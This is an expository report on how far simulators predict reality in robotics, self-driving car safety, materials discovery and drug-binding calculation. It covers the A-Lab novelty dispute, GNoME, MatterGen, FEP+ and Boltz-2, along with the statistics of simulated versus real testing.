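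Even a simple simulator can sometimes give accurate absolute scores. For *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator with little visual realism to check policies while they were still training. Their object-grasping policy succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 83% in reality, and a version of π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time in simulation and 25% in reality. The close match could be partly luck, because the simulated tests drew on 915 objects while the real ones used 25 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

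### When developers optimize the simulated score

None of the policies in SimFoundry's rankings had trained in its simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained some that had, and for these the ranking could fail completely. They tested three versions of π0.5 on storing the marker in a drawer:

| Training data | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations | 60% | 20% |
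| Real demonstrations | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

The first two versions ranked in the opposite order on the real robot from their order in simulation. The first and third had the same simulated score, but one was more than four times as successful in reality. In another test, a two-armed robot trained on a simulated copy of the scene put the trash away in 97% of simulated trials but in none of the real ones.

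Training favors policies that the simulator overrates, as the first section explained. Choosing between finished policies does the same to a lesser degree. Suppose ten policies are equally good, but the simulator's errors shift their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, and with a hundred policies, about 13. Coding agents worsen the problem because they can revise a robot's program repeatedly until it passes. Li and colleagues therefore argue that tests must be reliable enough "to trust under search".

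The paired method still works under these conditions if engineers run the real trials after choosing the policy. A simulator that overrates the policy does so in both simulated averages, so the error cancels on average. Engineers may lose the saving, however, because ρ falls if the simulated score no longer follows the real one. They also need new real trials for each new version, because if they keep choosing versions by their scores on the same trials, they will start to select for luck in those trials as well.

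### Rare failures

Average performance is a poor guide to how often a car will crash, because crashes are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher.

The formula for real trials saved is not much help for measuring crash rates. Luo and colleagues measured distances to other cars and to the center of the lane, and acknowledge that focusing on averages may miss safety-critical problems. Suppose a simulator correctly predicted 90% of real crashes and produced one false crash for every crash it missed. Because crashes are rare, ρ would be about 0.9. Measuring a crash rate to within 20% normally takes about 100 real crashes, and the simulator would reduce that to 19. Developers would still have to wait for those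 crashes to happen, and a new version of the software could have a different crash rate.

A correlation of 0.9 may also be optimistic for dangerous situations. Luo and colleagues compared two driving simulators. Other cars follow fixed paths in the first and react in the second, which takes more compute. They measured how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. Even between these two simulators, the correlation was only 0.43, which would reduce the number of runs needed in the second simulator by at most 18%.

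Simulation can help more by making rare situations common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every million miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 simulated runs, or 2%. The estimated crash rate from this situation is

0.02 × 1 per million miles = 1 per 50 million miles

A car would have to drive about 10 billion miles to experience the same situation 10,000 times. The estimated crash rate depends on both how often the situation occurs and how often the car crashes in it. If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the real crash rate will be double the estimate, even if the simulated physics is perfect. Badithela and colleagues point out that the real mix of driving conditions is difficult to reproduce in a simulator. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous situation that nobody has thought to simulate.

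Companies now use generative models to widen the range of situations they can simulate. In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, introduced a world model for driving based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behavior of other vehicles, and create events that Waymo's cars have almost never recorded, such as a tornado. Waymo said its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and billions of miles in simulation.

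These models make it easier to create unusual scenes, but the rarest scenes have the least real data for checking the predictions. A scene can still be useful if it reveals a mistake that engineers can recognize, such as a car failing to slow down for an obstacle. Estimating how often the car would crash requires much more accuracy, both in the scene and in the estimated frequency of such scenes.

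Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, tested its software extensively in simulation, but an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, revealed a failure that this testing had not prevented. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision.

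Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, so software that does it could score well on average across simulated crashes. To catch this fault, a simulated test would have needed a person trapped under the car, sensor readings realistic enough to cause the same misclassification, and a score that penalized the car for moving.

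## Computed materials and their laboratory tests

Materials researchers have far more candidate compounds than they can test. As Merchant and Cubuk note in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), each new stable crystal can take months of experiments, so researchers use simulators to decide which compounds to make. These simulators mostly calculate energy, because a compound is unlikely to form or last if its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other materials.

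### Density functional theory

A crystal's energy depends mainly on its electrons. They repel one another, so an exact calculation has to treat all their positions together. A single iron atom's 26 electrons have 78 coordinates, so a grid with only ten points per coordinate would have 10⁷⁸ points.

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space, which needs only three coordinates. A theorem from 1964 guarantees that the density is enough to determine the lowest possible energy. Apart from the repulsion between the nuclei, which is easy to calculate, a DFT program adds up four parts:

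energy = electron motion + attraction to the nuclei + average repulsion + exchange-correlation

The program can calculate the first three accurately. The exchange-correlation part corrects for the ways electrons avoid one another, and nobody knows a usable exact formula for it, so researchers choose among approximations called functionals. Large databases have mostly used one called PBE. A newer one, r²SCAN, is generally more accurate but takes about five times as long, according to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023).

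The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a crystal model twice as large takes about eight times as long. Merchant and colleagues say routine simulations of moving atoms are limited to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

Researchers usually give DFT errors in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. For scale, the thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) compares calculated formation energies, the energies released when elements combine, with measured ones. The average error was 164 meV per atom for PBE and 87 for r²SCAN.

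Some of this error cancels when researchers compare one compound with another. As with simulated policies, an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one ranks first. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) cites a test on 646 reactions in which compounds break down into other compounds. PBE was off by 70 meV per atom in that test, and SCAN, the predecessor of r²SCAN, was off by 59.

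### Energy above the hull

To find out whether a compound is stable, researchers compare it with every combination of other compounds that its atoms could form. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy 400 meV per atom below that of the pure elements. A candidate, A₃B, could break down into AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each. That mixture has an energy of

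½ × (−400) + ½ × 0 = −200 meV per atom

If DFT gives −180 meV for A₃B, the candidate is 20 meV above the mixture. It is much more stable than the pure elements, but it could still lower its energy by breaking down into the mixture. If DFT gives −230 meV, the candidate is 30 meV below the mixture, so it is stable.

On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound's distance above this boundary is its energy above the hull, which is zero if the compound is stable. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about half of the compounds in the main database of experimental crystals are on the hull, and that 90% of the rest are within 67 meV per atom of it. Diamond is one of these. It is slightly less stable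 than graphite at ordinary pressure but converts to graphite too slowly to notice.

Those 67 meV are about the size of DFT's typical error, so a calculation often can't show which side of the hull a compound is on.

Even a compound that really is on the hull may be very hard to make. The hull is based only on energies, usually at absolute zero, and leaves out how the atoms get from the ingredients to the product. Mixed powders usually react through intermediate compounds, and the reaction can get stuck at one of them. Heat can also favor a different product. Schlesinger and colleagues compare two oxides, LaGaO₃ and LaNb₃O₉, both about 30 meV above the hull. Chemists have made both, but the recipe for LaNb₃O₉ is much less selective, because its ingredients release more energy by forming a competitor, LaNbO₄.

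Machine learning cannot yet reliably predict whether a compound can be made. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four models built for this task and found that they generally overestimated the chance of success. The training data included few failed syntheses, since chemists mostly publish the ones that work.

### Learned copies of DFT

A learned interatomic potential is a neural network trained on DFT calculations of a crystal's energy and the force on each atom. It predicts these quantities for new arrangements from the types and positions of neighboring atoms. Because the predictions depend mostly on local surroundings, doubling the number of atoms only about doubles the computing time, so researchers can simulate larger crystals for longer.

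The network also learns DFT's errors. If DFT puts a compound's energy 100 meV too high, a perfect copy will too, and a real network adds errors of its own. The network's own errors matter most near the hull. Of the compounds that are 20 meV above the hull, a network with a typical error of 30 meV would wrongly place about a quarter below it. An early version of *Matbench Discovery*, a Materials Project benchmark for such networks, warns that even accurate networks can produce many false positives for this reason. The best networks still found stable crystals up to five times as often as random selection. The published version, *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), treats the networks as filters for choosing which candidates get a full DFT calculation.

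"Universal" potentials, trained on most of the periodic table, have made this kind of filtering routine. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes learned potentials as "practically useful" but says that truly universal ones still need harder tests and better estimates of their own uncertainty. *UniFFBench* (2025) points out that more than 20 universal potentials already existed, with almost no systematic comparisons with laboratory measurements. Most benchmarks compared them with further DFT calculations.

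### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Merchant and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used neural networks called GNoME to search for stable crystals on a very large scale:

1. A program generated over a billion candidates, mainly by replacing some or all of the atoms of an element in a known crystal with a similar element. A second method started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising one.
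2. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy, and the program discarded those that seemed too far above the hull.
3. DFT calculated the energies of the remaining candidates.
4. The researchers added these results to the training data, retrained the networks and repeated the process, for six rounds in total.

Fewer than 6% of the crystals that the networks selected at first were stable according to DFT, but by the end over 80% were. The search found 2.2 million structures below the hull of earlier databases. Many of them competed with one another, so 381,000 were left on the updated hull, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before.

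The final networks' predictions were within 11 meV per atom of DFT's on average, but they could be further from the real values because DFT itself has a much larger error. The feedback in step 4 came only from DFT, so more rounds could make the networks better at predicting DFT's results but couldn't reveal DFT's mistakes.

Merchant and colleagues checked their predictions in two ways outside this loop. They recalculated some of the crystals with r²SCAN, and 84% of those with two or three elements remained stable. They also found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These 736 structures are good evidence that the search can find real compounds, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other predicted structures chemists had tried to make.

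*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the compounds on the list were new, credible and useful at the same time.

### The A-Lab and the dispute over its results

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was built to test such predictions quickly. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, and checked the list against DeepMind's data. They kept only compounds that were on the hull or within 10 meV of it and that should survive in open air.

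For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then estimated how much of the powder was the target. If the target made up half or less, the laboratory used its record of which intermediate compounds had formed to choose other ingredients. In one case, the first recipe formed intermediates that could release only 8 meV per atom by turning into the target. With a different route, that step could release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

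The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the diffraction patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found problems with 35. Some had several problems:

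- For 24 compounds, there was no evidence that the elements were arranged in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
- For 18, the proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very badly.
- For eight, the researchers had fitted the pattern with a different structure from the one predicted.
- Three were already in the database of known crystals.

The first problem is that a standard DFT calculation has to put one definite element at each site, while in a real crystal two elements may share the same sites at random. An ordered version of a familiar disordered material can therefore look like a new compound. For example, the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a solid solution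 of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists had studied for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalyzed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and classed four as inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

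The correction doesn't fully settle the dispute, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is reasonable for judging whether robots can make a particular powder, and the A-Lab did well by it. But if DFT predicts a new ordered compound and the laboratory makes a known disordered one, the prediction has failed. The A-Lab's 63% is therefore better evidence for automated synthesis than for computed discovery.

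The laboratory needed a lot of physical testing even with its targets chosen in advance. It tried 353 recipes, about ten for every compound it made, and only 30% produced their target. At a rate of 57 targets every 17 days, a laboratory like this would need more than 300 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals.

Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three other failures to errors in the calculations. One of these targets, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, kept turning into LaMnO₃, a common compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV per atom above the hull. Because that error made LaMnO₃ look unstable, the target looked stable.

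### MatterGen's compound

GNoME generated candidates and then evaluated them. MatterGen, a Microsoft model, instead generates crystals that should have a requested property. It starts with random atoms and gradually rearranges them into a crystal, much as image generators turn random noise into a picture.

In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to design materials with four different values of the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression from all sides. A material with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa), for example, shrinks in volume by about 0.5% under a pressure of 1 GPa. They generated 8,192 candidates for each value and filtered them down to 75, first with MatterSim, a learned potential, and then with density functional theory (DFT). Experts picked four to make, and one synthesis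 succeeded.

The product was a disordered version of the predicted crystal, TaCr₂O₆.

| Bulk modulus of TaCr₂O₆ | Value |
|---|---|
| Requested from MatterGen | 200 GPa |
| Calculated with DFT for the ordered crystal | 222 GPa |
| Average of four measurements | 158 GPa |
| Highest of the four measurements | 169 GPa |

Zeni and colleagues describe the result as within 20% of the target, based on the highest measurement. They argue that this measurement is the best estimate because gaps in the powder sample probably made the material seem softer than it is. The average measurement is 21% below the target and 29% below the DFT prediction.

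The measured values also depend partly on DFT. The researchers pressed a small tip into the sample to measure its Young's modulus E, which describes stiffness when a material is stretched or squeezed in one direction. They then converted it to the bulk modulus K with

K = E / (3(1 − 2ν))

where ν, the Poisson ratio, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. They used the DFT value of 0.30. If the true value were 0.25, the bulk modulus would be 20% lower.

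Disorder also led to a dispute about novelty, as it had with the A-Lab. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, shows that the X-ray pattern fits a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that chemists first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The known compound has equal amounts of the two metals, whereas the target had twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt's fit gives a composition between the two, slightly closer to the known compound. Chemists disagree about whether a new ratio within a known series counts as a new material. The known compound is also stiffer, at 181 GPa.

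### A stricter test of the databases

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard, counting a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 targets that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the elements together with an electric arc, and examined the products by X-ray diffraction.

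| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure, or another ordered structure with the same composition | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| A different disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the 34 met the strict standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The true number of correct structures could be a little higher, because X-rays can't distinguish order from disorder in three of the ten disordered products. Arc melting may also have failed to make compounds that another method could.

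Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 had a calculated energy below the hull in one and above it in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for signs that could have predicted the outcome. Eleven targets were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted risk of disorder, and had a structure that small vibrations wouldn't break up. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. All three checks take little computation because they need no new DFT calculations. But the researchers drew this pattern from the same 34 results it explains, so it may work less well on new targets. Three of the eight were compounds that chemists had already made.

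A large stability margin seems to help too. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. All belonged to one well-understood chemical family, and the purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, a margin well above DFT's typical error. In another study, which tested 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, none formed.

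### Why a weak simulator can still be useful for screening

A success rate of three in 34 could be much better than blind guessing. A simulator can be wrong about most candidates and still save a great deal of testing, because researchers need to find only a few good ones.

Suppose a laboratory wants the highest value of some normally distributed property and can test 100 materials. If it picks them at random, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

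Now suppose it first ranks a million candidates with a simulator whose results have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with the real values, and tests the top 100. In simulation, those 100 average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean. Their real average is only half as high:

0.5 × 3.96 = 1.98

The real values of these 100 materials still vary, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. The best of the 100 will be about 2.5 × 0.87 = 2.17 above the group's average, which puts it a little over 4.1 standard deviations above the overall average. Finding a material that good by random testing would take roughly 35,000 tests instead of 100.

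The same correlation would save at most 25% of the tests needed to measure an average, according to the formula for real trials saved. Screening benefits far more because the simulator can search a million candidates and leave only 100 to test in the laboratory.

The calculation assumes that the relationship between simulated and real values is the same at the top of the ranking as elsewhere, which may not be true. Ranking materials by simulated value favors those whose simulated values are too high, just as choosing the best of many simulated policies does. If each simulated value is the real value plus an independent random error, a correlation of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the top candidates' simulated lead over the average comes from error. The estimate of 4.1 already accounts for that much error.

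A rare but large error would do more damage. Suppose the simulator greatly overrates one candidate in 10,000, perhaps because it has the wrong energy for a competing compound, as with LaMnO₃. Among a million candidates, it would overrate about 100, enough to fill the whole list for testing. Measuring the correlation on a random sample of 1,000 candidates would hardly reveal the problem, since the sample would probably contain none of the overrated ones. The laboratory's 100 tests might then find nothing better than random picks would.

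Failed syntheses also reduce the benefit. If the laboratory could make only ten of the top 100, the best of those ten would be about 3.3 standard deviations above average. Ranking by the wrong property can waste the whole effort, because a very stable crystal can still be useless.

Researchers can catch some of these errors by checking the top candidates with a second functional, as Merchant and colleagues did. This check won't catch errors that both functionals share, such as those caused by leaving out disorder. Testing a small, varied batch first can reveal these shared errors before the laboratory has spent its budget.

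### Automated laboratories and materials in use

Laboratories that use each result to choose the next experiment have worked especially well for materials made from liquids. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. It adjusted the recipes to make the light brighter and purer at six target colors, then scaled up production 30-fold. In May 2026, StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reported that an automated laboratory had found similar crystals that were brighter and lead-free in 12 hours. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* mentions a system that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per working day.

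These laboratories speed up physical tests instead of replacing them. They measure the property they are trying to improve, so an error in DFT can't misdirect their experiments for long. But they mostly adjust recipes for kinds of material that chemists already know how to make, whereas GNoME searches for compounds that nobody has made.

Work with powders and metals is harder to automate. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) names high temperatures and processes with many steps as the main obstacles to automating it on a large scale. The A-Lab heated each sample for only four hours and couldn't regrind a powder partway through, which chemists often do. When people reground and reheated some of the failed samples, two more targets formed.

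Computed materials have had little practical impact so far. Di Gianluca and colleagues attribute nearly all functional materials in use today to expertise, trial and error, and luck. The papers on GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen report compounds and predictions but no commercial products.

Making a compound is only an early step towards using it. GNoME's list includes 528 promising lithium conductors, which could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. For each one, someone would have to find a way to make it, measure how well the real material conducts, and charge and discharge test batteries for months to see whether it lasts.

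## Simulated drug binding and the rest of drug development

Drug designers, like materials researchers, use simulators mainly to decide which compounds are worth making. Most drugs work by binding (attaching) to a particular protein in the body, called the target, and changing what that protein does. The simulators in this section predict how tightly a molecule will bind. A drug that binds its target tightly can work at a low dose, and one that binds other proteins only weakly should cause fewer side effects.

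Chemists describe binding with a dissociation constant, K, which is the concentration at which half of the target proteins have a molecule attached. A smaller K means tighter binding. Simulators calculate a free energy of binding instead, and the two are related by

ΔG = kT ln K

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol. Because of the logarithm, a change of 1.4 kcal/mol makes binding ten times tighter or weaker, and an error of 1 kcal/mol puts K off by a factor of about five.

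This makes the calculation very demanding. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug described below, has a binding energy of about −15.7 kcal/mol. An error of 9% in that figure would change the predicted K tenfold.

### Turning one molecule into another

Drug designers usually want to compare two similar molecules, A and B, to find out whether a small change improves binding. Relative free-energy calculation, often called free energy perturbation or FEP, does this without simulating either molecule entering the protein:

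1. Engineers start with a three-dimensional structure of the protein with A in its binding site, and surround it with simulated water.
2. They define a setting, λ, that is 0 for molecule A and 1 for molecule B. In between, the molecule is a blend of the two that could not exist in reality.
3. At each of a dozen or so values of λ, the program simulates how all the atoms move.
4. From snapshots of this movement, it calculates the free energy needed to get from each value of λ to the next, and adds up the stages.
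5. It repeats the whole process with the molecule in water and no protein.
6. It subtracts the second total from the first.

The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the last step as

ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

For example, if turning A into B takes 3.0 kcal/mol in the protein and 4.4 in water, ΔΔG is −1.4, so B binds about ten times more tightly than A. The subtraction works because the change in free energy depends only on the start and end states, so binding A and then turning it into B gives the same total change as turning A into B in water and then binding B.

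The small stages in step 2 are there because of how the program averages its snapshots. If U is the energy of a snapshot, the free energy of going from A to B is

ΔG = −kT ln ⟨exp(−(U_B − U_A)/kT)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over snapshots of A. Suppose B has an extra group of atoms that would collide with the protein in 999 of every 1,000 snapshots. Collisions have such high energies that those snapshots add almost nothing to the average. If the energy stays the same in the one remaining snapshot, the average is 0.001 and ΔG is 4.1 kcal/mol. A run that happened to include two such snapshots would give 3.7, and a run with none would give infinity. When the group grows in small stages, the protein and water have time to move out of its way, and no stage depends on a few lucky snapshots.

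Rigorous binding free energy calculations take a lot of computing. In *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023) used 12 values of λ for ordinary changes and 24 for changes in electric charge. The simulation at each value ran for 20 nanoseconds in steps of 4 femtoseconds, or 5 million steps. An ordinary comparison is simulated in both protein and water, so it takes about 120 million steps.

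The method still has several sources of error. The formulas for the forces between atoms are approximate, and 20 nanoseconds may be too short for the protein to change shape. Engineers can also start from the wrong structure. For one protein, Ross and colleagues didn't know whether some molecules carried an extra proton. When they simulated both forms, the typical error fell from 2.1 to 1.6 kcal/mol, or from a factor of 34 to a factor of 15 in binding affinity.

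### How far laboratory tests disagree

Ross and colleagues tested FEP+, a commercial program from the company Schrödinger, on 1,237 molecules with known binding strengths. They also collected 62 cases in which two laboratory tests, or assays, had measured the binding of the same molecules to the same protein. In both comparisons, they looked at the difference in binding between pairs of molecules.

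| | Assay compared with another assay | FEP+ compared with an assay |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root-mean-square) error | 0.91 kcal/mol, a factor of 4.6 | 1.25 kcal/mol, a factor of 8 |
| Pairs that agree within 1 kcal/mol | 83% | 57.5% |
| Pairs more than 2 kcal/mol apart | 2.1% | 12.9% |
| Agreement on which molecules bind best (R²) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Assays can disagree for mundane reasons. In one study, a molecule stuck to glass containers but not plastic ones, which distorted its measured binding. Repeating the same assay doesn't reveal such problems. Repeats typically varied by only 0.23 kcal/mol, so most of the disagreement came from differences between assays.

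This limits what anyone can show about a simulator. If two assays have independent errors of the same size, each is typically off by 0.91/√2 = 0.64 kcal/mol. A perfect simulator would then appear to be wrong by 0.64 when compared with one assay. A simulator with a real error of 0.2 would appear to be wrong by

√(0.64² + 0.2²) = 0.67

Telling the two apart would take a very large and careful experiment. Averaging four different assays would cut the assay error to 0.32 kcal/mol, but few projects measure the same molecules in four ways. By the same reasoning, part of FEP+'s apparent error of 1.25 kcal/mol comes from the assays. Its own error is about 1.07 kcal/mol, or a factor of six in binding affinity.

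FEP+ was therefore nearly as accurate as an assay on these molecules, though clearly worse at ranking them. But all the researchers worked at Schrödinger, and they had the measured answers while preparing the structures. Most of the molecules also came from earlier papers on free-energy calculation, which are more likely to describe proteins where the method works. Ross and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that errors are usually larger in live projects. *Estimation of Absolute Binding Free Energies for Drugs That Bind Multiple Proteins*, an academic paper, puts errors near 1 kcal/mol only for molecules with the same charge, and reports that errors on large sets are often several kcal/mol.

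### Boltz-2, a learned predictor

Boltz-2 is a neural network that predicts binding without simulating any movement. It first predicts the three-dimensional structure of the protein and molecule together, then uses that structure to estimate the binding strength. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report in *Boltz-2* that it approaches the accuracy of free-energy calculation and is over 1,000 times faster.

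The learned copies of DFT in the previous section were trained on calculations, so they reproduced DFT's errors. Boltz-2 learned binding from laboratory results, including about 1.2 million measured binding strengths, so its training data contained the disagreements between assays. To reduce their effect, Passaro and colleagues trained it mainly on differences between molecules measured in the same assay, so that a constant offset between two laboratories would cancel.

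On four well-studied proteins, Boltz-2's predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with measured binding. The training data for binding excluded these proteins and any with sequences at least 90% identical to theirs, but could still include more distant relatives. Boltz-2 also beat every entry in a 2024 prediction contest with 140 protein-molecule pairs, although its predictions were made after the contest had ended.

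A harder test used eight sets of unpublished measurements from the drug company Recursion, which helped develop Boltz-2. The correlation was above 0.55 on three of the eight, but performance was limited on the other five. Passaro and colleagues include this result as a warning that success on public tests may not carry over to real projects.

They also used Boltz-2 to search about 525,000 molecules in two commercial collections for ones that bind TYK2, the target of zasocitinib. If Boltz-2 is 1,000 times faster than a free-energy calculation, the search took no more computing than about 525 of those calculations. Free-energy calculations, rather than laboratory measurements, then suggested that 18 of the 20 top-ranked molecules bind, compared with none of ten random ones. As with the tokamak simulators, checking one computational method against another can miss errors that both share.

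### Tests by other researchers

Later tests of Boltz-2 gave mixed results. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews several of them. On ten varied proteins, Boltz-2 barely beat docking, a much quicker method that fits a molecule into the protein and scores the fit with a rough formula. It did better at separating binders from non-binders in very large collections of molecules. Given one binder and one non-binder, it ranked the binder higher about 75% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for docking programs.

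More worryingly, Boltz-2's prediction hardly changed when researchers moved the molecule within the protein or altered the parts of the protein that touch it, though both should strongly affect real binding. The review suggests that Boltz-2 is interpolating between similar training examples instead of modeling the physics. But it also describes an error in some of the training data that Boltz-2's predictions didn't repeat, which one researcher took as a sign that it had learned some physics. The same researcher found that it did poorly when water molecules were trapped between the drug and the protein. Passaro and colleagues had already listed water among the things that Boltz-2's binding predictor doesn't explicitly handle.

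Boltz-2 did much better in *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns*, which tested it on kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs target. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.81 with measured binding strengths, compared with 0.53 for a simple method that used each drug's average strength. Its predictions also followed the effects of mutations, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding. The results may differ because chemists have studied kinases heavily, so Boltz-2 had more similar examples to learn from.

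Even in that test, Boltz-2 underestimated how tightly strong binders bind and overestimated how tightly weak ones do. This matters little when a chemist only wants to know which of two molecules binds better. It matters more for a drug that has to bind one protein extremely tightly and related proteins hardly at all, because both errors shrink the predicted difference.

*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a second model on compounds for four targets from the drug company Sanofi. The second model used only the molecules' chemical structures, not the protein. Their predictions agreed well for only one target, for which public databases already contained similar molecules. For the other three, a chemist would need laboratory measurements to choose between the models.

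### AI agents that combine the methods

Systems from 2026 put Boltz-2 inside a larger program that proposes molecules, scores them and tries to improve them. *ToolMol* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this by repeatedly modifying promising molecules. To justify using Boltz-2 for the scores, the paper compares it with free-energy calculations for 32 known molecules. The correlation with those calculations was about 0.65 for Boltz-2 and 0.3 for docking. These figures again compare one calculation with another, not with measured binding.

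A correlation of 0.65 is useful for choosing from a fixed list. But an agent that keeps changing molecules to raise their scores will also find the predictor's mistakes, just as a robot policy finds flaws in simulated physics. As a partial safeguard, the Sanofi tests required every proposed molecule to pass PoseBusters, a program that rejects physically impossible structures. PoseBusters catches overlapping atoms, but not plausible structures whose binding strength the predictor overestimates.

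Another safeguard is to check the best molecules with a slower method. The agent in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) can use both Boltz-2 and free-energy calculation. But its free-energy runs last 10 picoseconds by default, to save money, which is 1/2,000 as long as each of Ross and colleagues' runs. A protein can hardly change shape in that time, so the accuracy figures for FEP+ are weak evidence of how accurate such short runs are. Users can lengthen the runs that compare two molecules, but not the ones that calculate a single molecule's binding.

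### Designing zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is one of the best examples of a drug designed with physics-based simulation. It targets TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals involved in inflammation. Three related enzymes, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, have an almost identical active site, and drugs that block them can cause heart problems and blood clots. The designers therefore needed a molecule that would block TYK2 without blocking the other three.

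Nimbus Therapeutics, which Schrödinger's chief executive co-founded, started with the active site of TYK2. According to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024), the team used FEP+ to score 4,000 proposed molecules for solubility and for binding to TYK2 and related proteins. Chemists made 46 of them, and nine (about 20%) met the project's requirements. Nobody made molecules that FEP+ had rejected for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the simulation improved the odds.

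The best molecule from this work was still only moderately selective against JAK1 and JAK3. Then scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that a drug could block TYK2 by binding to a different part, the regulatory domain, which varies more between the four enzymes. Nimbus abandoned its first candidate and switched to targeting that domain. FEP+ had helped find the most selective molecules for the original site, but the idea of using another site came from laboratory biology.

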